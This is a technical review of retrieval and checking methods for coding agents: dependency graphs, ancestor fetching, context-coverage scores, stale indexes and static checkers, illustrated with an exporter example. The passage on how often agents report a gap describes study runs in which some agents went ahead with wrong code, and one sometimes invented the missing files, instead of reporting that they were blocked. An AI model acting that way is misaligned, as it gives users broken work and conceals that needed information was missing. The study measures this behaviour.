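The links helped at every context length. The largest gain, 7 points, amounts to 18 problems, and the gains at 15 and 20 functions amount to about five and seven. The smaller differences may be chance, because these are single runs and the agent fixed about 11 fewer problems using containment links with 15 functions than with 10. The clearer benefit was lower token use. With ten functions and containment links, the agent fixed slightly more problems than with 20 functions from similarity search and used less than half as many tokens.

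When mini-SWE-agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept its usual search tools, it made 12 more fixes with SpIDER's lists of ten functions and two more with lists of five. The researchers say the gain of two is within the normal variation between runs. Prepared lists evidently help less when an agent can search for itself.

### How much a graph costs and how accurate it is

How long a graph takes to build depends on what its links record. LocAgent's graph takes a few seconds for a typical project, because a parser can read imports, class lines and the names of called functions from the text. RepoScope took 262 seconds for PyFilesystem alone, presumably because it also uses a tool to work out the types of variables and return values. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a full dependency graph for more than 100,000 lines took several hours. Every change to the code can also make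 some of the links wrong.

Inheritance links are among the easiest to collect, because the parent's name is in the class line and the import lines usually show which file it comes from. Calls are harder, particularly in Python, where you can't tell from `store.save(rows)` alone what kind of object `store` is.

DyRetriever uses a language model to read the code and name the calls, so the accuracy of its graph depends on the model. The researchers checked 60 expansions by hand and report that the model found every dependency for 93.22 percent of the functions. No whole number out of 60 gives that percentage, but 55 out of 59 does, so one case probably dropped out. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 84 to 97 percent. Most of the functions were also easy, with about 40 percent having fewer than five dependencies and only one having more than ten. The researchers say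 mistakes can happen when a function is hundreds of lines long or has many dependencies.

They compare this with 77.4 to 99.2 percent for tools that analyse the code without running it. The two measures may not be comparable, because the tools' figures may count how many of the reported calls are real. A tool could then score 99 percent and still miss many calls, whereas the model's figure counts only functions with nothing missing.

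A model can use clues that a parser ignores, such as a variable named `filesystem`, but it can skip a call in a long function and has to reread the code for each request. DyRetriever's check for invented names compares only names. Several classes in the exporter project have a method called `_write`, so finding a function with that name doesn't prove it's the right one.

For inheritance, a parser is usually the better choice. It reads every class line in a project with very little compute and doesn't stop after two levels, a mistake many agents in the automotive study made. It fails when the text doesn't name the parent class, for example when a program creates a class while running or a tool generates the file.

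### Fetching every ancestor

None of the systems above reliably supplies all of a class's ancestors, although the task itself is simple. A program first needs a list of each class's parents, which a parser can produce. It then climbs the list until it runs out of classes in the project:

```python
parents = {
    "CustomerExporter": ["RecordExporter"],
    "RecordExporter": ["BaseExporter"],
    "BaseExporter": ["ABC"],
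}

def ancestors(name):
    found = []
    waiting = list(parents[name])
    while waiting:
        parent = waiting.pop(0)
        if parent in parents and parent not in found:
            found.append(parent)
            waiting.extend(parents[parent])
    return found
```

`ancestors("CustomerExporter")` returns `RecordExporter` and `BaseExporter`. It leaves out `ABC`, a Python standard library class that any model can use without seeing its code. A real version would have to distinguish classes that share a name across files and follow imports that rename a class. It should also include parents from less familiar outside libraries, whose code is not in the project.

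Code editors already use programs called language servers to answer questions such as where a name is defined, and some of these can also list a class's parents. An agent that could query one would not have to search the text for each ancestor. Python also lists all of a class's ancestors in an attribute named `__mro__`, in the order it searches them for a method, which matters when several parents define the same method. But reading this attribute requires loading the project's code, which may need installed packages or a working database.

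If the request is for a new class, the search has to start from the parent class named in the request, since the new class doesn't exist yet. If no parent is named, the search has no starting point.

The retriever also has to decide how much of each ancestor to include. Signatures are short, but the signature of `export` gives no information about private fields. One compromise would be to include the full code of constructors, required methods, and any method that calls something a subclass can override, and only the signatures of the rest. In the exporter project, that rule would keep all of `export`, because it calls `_rows` and `_write`.

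Even the full code of ancestor classes costs fairly little to include. At ten tokens a line, `RecordExporter` and `BaseExporter` come to about 250 tokens. Three ancestors of 300 lines each would take 9,000 tokens, more than twice RepoScope's 4,096-token limit for the whole prompt but less than 1 percent of Claude Fable 5.2's context window. They would cost about seven cents at list price the first time and a fraction of a cent for each later request that reuses the text. SpIDER's search along call links used about twelve times as many tokens per Python task as these three ancestors would.

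The retrieved context grows quickly if the retriever also follows inheritance links from parent classes down to their subclasses. Starting from `CustomerExporter`, it then reaches every other exporter in two steps. With 50 exporters of 60 lines each, that adds 30,000 tokens of mostly repetitive code, when one or two siblings would be enough to show how a subclass should look.

The retriever still needs to follow inheritance down to child classes in a case like the phone list, where the right parent, `MemberPage`, is a child of the class the model found. But it doesn't need to include every child's code. It could list each child's class line with a one-line description, which would take about 1,000 tokens for 50 classes, and the model could then request the full code of the one it picks.

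## Can a system notice that its context is incomplete or out of date?

A model may write `filesystem.isfile(path)` because it has read the method's definition or because it has inferred the method from `isdir` and `listdir`. The line looks the same either way, and nothing in the context marks the missing definition. A system therefore needs other information to notice the gap. It can compare the retrieved code with the project before the model writes, or check the new code afterwards.

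### How often agents report a gap

The simplest warning would come from the model itself. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) built tasks with eight parts, each depending on an arbitrary number in its own small file. They deleted some of the files or replaced their contents with a stub of the same length. Each part had four tests, and the median run failed exactly four tests for each missing number.

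No agent could finish the task with all eight numbers missing, so the useful response was to stop and report the problem. The table shows how many runs did this.

| Model and agent program | Runs | Reported being blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 8 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5, Codex CLI | 8 | 0 |
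| GLM-5.2, opencode | 6 | 0 |

GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 went ahead with wrong code every time, and Haiku wrote the missing files itself in three of its eight runs. The samples are tiny, though another 96 runs with Haiku gave almost the same rate, 13.5 percent. Mohammadi and colleagues call the difference a property of the model. The results for the four Claude models support that, since all four ran in Claude Code. But GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 each ran in a different program, which could partly explain why they went ahead.

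These agents could notice the gap because the task called for a number and the file that should have held it was empty or missing. A model that overrides `export` without having seen `BaseExporter` isn't searching for missing information, so even an agent that always reports empty files would have nothing to report.

A supervising program could instead track which files an agent opens and raise an alarm when a needed one isn't among them. But the model may have learned some of the needed facts in training. Suppose an edit needs a set of facts, of which the agent has read R, the model learned P in training, and U are missing. A program that tracks only file reads will count P + U as missing, so it raises exactly P false alarms. In a simulation of this, the program reported missing facts in 119 of the 124 runs that had every fact they needed. On real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a score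 based on which neighbouring files an agent had read separated successes from failures no better than chance.

### Scoring the context before the model writes

Qin and Xie found that similarity scores are a poor way to detect problems with the context. RCL, which Ravuri published in September 2026, instead compares the retrieved code with the project's structure.

RCL starts from the place where the new code will go. Using a map of the project's calls, parent classes and imports, it lists the definitions that the code will probably need. Coverage is the share of those definitions that the search returned. Novelty, which RCL averages over the definitions still missing, estimates how unlikely the model is to know them already. It depends on how rare the name's pattern is in public code, whether the name looks like an in-house one, and how familiar a language model says it is. The two combine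 into one number:

confidence = coverage × (1 − novelty)

If the confidence is below a set threshold, RCL searches again for the missing definitions with high novelty. If the confidence is still too low after a fixed number of rounds, the model writes the code anyway and RCL labels the code for human review.

Suppose the search for `CustomerExporter` returns `RecordExporter` without `BaseExporter`. The new class needs the constructor, `_rows`, `_write` and `export`, and the context has all of them except `export`, so coverage is 0.75. `export` is a common name, so its novelty might be 0.2, which gives a confidence of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the method had an odd in-house name with a novelty of 0.9, the confidence would be 0.075. The formula treats a gap as mild when the name is familiar, even though a familiar name doesn't help a model guess that this `export` strips private fields.

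Because RCL averages the novelty of the missing definitions, its confidence can fall as the context improves. Suppose the code needs ten definitions and the search finds eight, and the two missing ones have novelties of 1 and 0. Confidence is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If a second search finds the one with novelty 0, coverage rises to 0.9, but the average novelty of what is still missing rises to 1, so confidence falls to zero.

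Ravuri tested RCL on nine requests in an invented codebase of 16 methods, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the code. With ordinary similarity search, the code contained ten calls to methods that don't exist. Retrieving more code for every request left that number at ten, and RCL lowered it to seven. RCL detected a gap and searched again for only three of the nine requests. On those three, calls to nonexistent methods fell from seven to three, but the code still called only 52 percent of the required methods, up from 39 percent.

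The most important error rate is the share of wrong answers that RCL passes as high-confidence, which Ravuri defines but doesn't report. The published averages allow a partial estimate, because they imply that the code for the other six requests called essentially every required method. RCL therefore flagged exactly the requests where ordinary search had fallen short, but the answers it passed still contained four invented calls.

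Nine requests are too few to establish a rate, and Ravuri scored the answers by matching text, without compiling or running the code. The codebase was also small enough to fit entirely in the prompt, so the test doesn't show whether the list of needed definitions would be accurate in a large project.

### When the retrieved code is out of date

A prepared index holds an earlier copy of the project, so a search can return outdated code. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, collected 17 functions from five Python projects, including Flask and Requests, whose arguments had changed from one commit to the next. A model had to write code that called each function after seeing the current version, the old version or neither, with nothing to indicate a version's age. The table shows how many of the 17 calls matched the old or the current arguments.

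| Version in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: old form | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: current form | GPT-4.1 mini: old form | GPT-4.1 mini: current form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 | 17 | 0 | 15 |
| Old | 15 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The 15 and 13 calls are 88 and 76 percent of the cases. These rates apply when the old version is the only evidence, and they don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice. The prompts told the models to rely on the retrieved code, and Weng and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound. They also kept only cases that Qwen could solve with the current version. Before that filter, Qwen used the old form in 79 percent of 19 cases.

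The models almost always failed without any code, so giving them old code didn't lower their success rate much. But with old code, their failures changed from miscellaneous wrong guesses to calls that had been correct one commit earlier. In 22 of the 28 old-form calls, the model left out an argument that the new version requires, which would normally make Python raise a `TypeError`.

A change to a method's behaviour that leaves its arguments the same would be harder to notice. If `BaseExporter` started stripping private fields last week but the index was built last month, the model would get the old version of `export`, which looks safe to override. The study includes no case of this kind.

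Adding the current version next to the old one helped, but Qwen still used the old form in 4 of the 17 cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 5, whichever version came first. Removing old code is therefore better than adding new code beside it. This should be easy for source files, because a system can store a fingerprint of each file in its index and check it against the file on disk before using a chunk. Weng and colleagues suggest similar checks but didn't test any. An agent that opens the files itself gets the current version, unless another agent changes a file after the first has read it.

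Written instructions have no equivalent check, because a project rules file can be the latest version and still describe how the code worked a year ago. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written standard that contradicted the surrounding code, and the agents followed the standard in all 39 runs. A second experiment measured how often agents chose the better of two ways to write something, such as storing money in whole cents rather than fractions. They did so every time when the standard agreed with the code, 33 percent of the time when they had only the code to learn from, and never when the standard required the worse form. Agents would presumably also follow an old note telling developers to override `export`, even with a correct `OrderExporter` in the same folder.

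The model's memory can be out of date in the same way. When Mohammadi and colleagues renamed five parts of a well-known Python library and gave agents the new names, the agents used only the new name for 30 percent of the renamed parts. When they renamed ten or more, this fell to 18 percent, and agents often used the old and new names in the same file.

### Checking the code against the whole project

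Ordinary programming tools can check code after the model writes it. A compiler or type checker compares each call with the definition it refers to, without running the code. Mypy and Pyright do this for Python, and a language server can report the same errors to an agent while it edits. These tools and the project's tests have access to the whole project, including any parent class missing from the model's context.

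Tools that check code without running it find only some of the errors. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, applied Mypy, Pyright and their own checker to Python programs written by six older or smaller models. The programs used public libraries, not project code. The tools detected 16 to 70 percent of all errors, and the researchers estimated that tools of this kind could detect at most 48.5 to 77 percent. False alarms were also common. On BigCodeBench tasks, only 34 percent of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged actually failed, so an agent that acted on every warning would spend much of its time repairing correct code.

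An error report also doesn't contain the missing definition. In 2024, Deshpande and colleagues designed RRR (Retrieve-Repotools-Reflect) to address this problem. GPT-4 writes a first version of a class, with the five most similar pieces of project code in its prompt, and the system compiles and tests the class. GPT-4 then reads the errors, chooses what to look up in the project, writes a short note on what went wrong, and tries again. One of the lookup tools lists all the members of a class, including inherited ones, so a model that looked up `RecordExporter` would find that `export` exists even if `BaseExporter` defines it. To see that `export` strips private fields, the model would have to request the method's code with another tool.

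They tested RRR with GPT-4 on RepoClassBench, their set of real classes to be written from English descriptions. The table gives Pass@1 in percent for the vaguer descriptions.

| Method | What GPT-4 received | Java | C# | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Error reports | 11.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| RepoCoder | Similar code | 42.1 | 0.3 | 18.0 |
| RRR | Similar code, error reports and lookups | 70.6 | 23.7 | 19.2 |

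Error reports alone did little to help GPT-4, because they showed that a name was wrong but didn't give the right one. The combination helped greatly in Java and C# but hardly at all in Python, which has no compiler to catch the errors in advance. The Python classes were also more than twice as long as the Java ones.

RRR got its feedback from the same tests that decided its score, so it could keep trying until it passed. A developer who asks for a new class seldom has finished tests for it. When RRR received only the compiler's messages and stopped as soon as the code compiled, it passed 54.0 percent of the Java classes, a drop of almost 17 points, while the C# result barely changed. Deshpande and colleagues call the loss marginal, which is fair for C# but not for Java. RRR used GPT-4, which is now an old model, but current coding agents work in much the same loop.

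### Finding the cause behind an error message

A `ModuleNotFoundError` may mean that an outside package isn't installed, or that the code imports a project file that doesn't exist. *Toward Executable Repository-Level Code Generation via Environment Alignment* (Pan, Shen et al., 2026) presents EnvGraph, a system that generates whole projects from a description and works out the cause of an error before attempting a repair. It maintains two maps of the project. One compares the outside packages the code uses with the ones it declares, and the other records the project's files, modules and names, along with any unresolved references.

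EnvGraph runs the project, and a language model converts the logs into a fixed format. A simple rule then picks one cause to repair, starting with missing packages, then broken references inside the project, then faulty logic, because an earlier problem can hide a later one. The system repeats this up to four times.

On RAL-Bench, a benchmark of 38 projects, GPT-5 passed 42.3 percent of the functional tests when it wrote each project in one go and 55.4 percent with EnvGraph. Without the step that identifies the cause of a failure, the score fell by 11.36 points to 44.1 percent, so GPT-5 gained almost nothing from running and revising the code without a diagnosis. The other two models lost much less, 3.03 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.66 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Pan and colleagues think stronger models make better use of the diagnosis, but with only 38 projects and such different results, the 11-point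 drop shouldn't be treated as typical of the method. Their abstract gives EnvGraph's lead over the best competing system as 5.72 to 5.87 percentage points, but those are relative gains, and the actual lead was 1.8 to 3.0 points.

EnvGraph would probably put all three exporter errors in the same category, faulty logic, because the project has all its packages and every import works. That category is also the largest among the failures EnvGraph leaves unsolved.

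### Checking while the model writes

*SemanticForge* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks code while the model is writing it. The system keeps the five best partial versions of the code. Each time the model proposes a token, a constraint solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical rules can all hold at once, checks for conflicts with the project's rules on types, argument counts, access to private members, and design. The system drops any version that breaks a rule. In principle, this would stop `filesystem.isfile` before the model had finished the line.

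Their evidence is weak. The model was Code Llama, from 2023, and the 4,250 tasks come from the researchers' own benchmark, which they promised to release once the paper was accepted. Pass@1 was 49.8 percent with the solver and 40.9 percent without it. The researchers report that the check removed 89, 52 or 49.8 percent of errors, depending on the error type and comparison. Their test without the solver supports a figure of about half, since the share of solutions that broke a rule was 31.2 percent without it and 14.7 percent with it. Even 14.7 percent is high for a system that is supposed to drop every violation, although the solver gives up after a tenth of a second. The researchers also say that a combined loss of 14.6 points is greater than the sum of two separate losses, but that sum is 16.2.

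The rules come from a code graph, so an outdated graph would produce outdated rules. With graphs that were 30 days out of date, Pass@1 fell from 49.8 to 45.7 percent.

### What each check would catch in the exporter project

The first attempt at `CustomerExporter` had three errors: a missing `_rows`, a constructor that didn't call the parent's, and an `export` that leaked private fields. The table applies the checks to each error.

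| Check | Missing `_rows` | Parent's constructor not called | Leaked private fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage score before writing | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Type checker | Yes | No | No |
| Rule that subclasses must call `super().__init__` | No | Yes | No |
| Running an export | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test that private fields stay out of the file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type checker, if the parent marks `export` as `@final` | Yes | No | Yes |

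A coverage score could trigger one warning for all three if its map includes inheritance and the request names `RecordExporter`. Type checkers accept the faulty constructor because `_store` appears in the parent's code, and they don't detect that the line creating it never runs. CodeQL has a rule for that mistake.

Both crashes show up as soon as someone runs an export, but only a check written to catch the leak will find it. Python ignores `@final`, its counterpart to Java's `final`, when the program runs, but type checkers report any subclass that overrides a method marked with it. Adding it takes one line in the parent class and protects every future exporter, whether or not the model has seen the parent. An agent that writes its own tests is less likely to catch the leak, because without the parent's code it has no reason to put a private field in the test data.

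The crashes can still lead an agent to the rule it missed. When `_write` fails because `_store` is missing, Python prints a traceback that includes the file name `record_exporter.py`. An agent that opens that file to understand the error will see that `export` strips the private fields, but an agent that only adds the missing attribute won't. In the version of the example where the rule is in `BaseExporter`, the code doesn't crash, so there is no traceback to follow.
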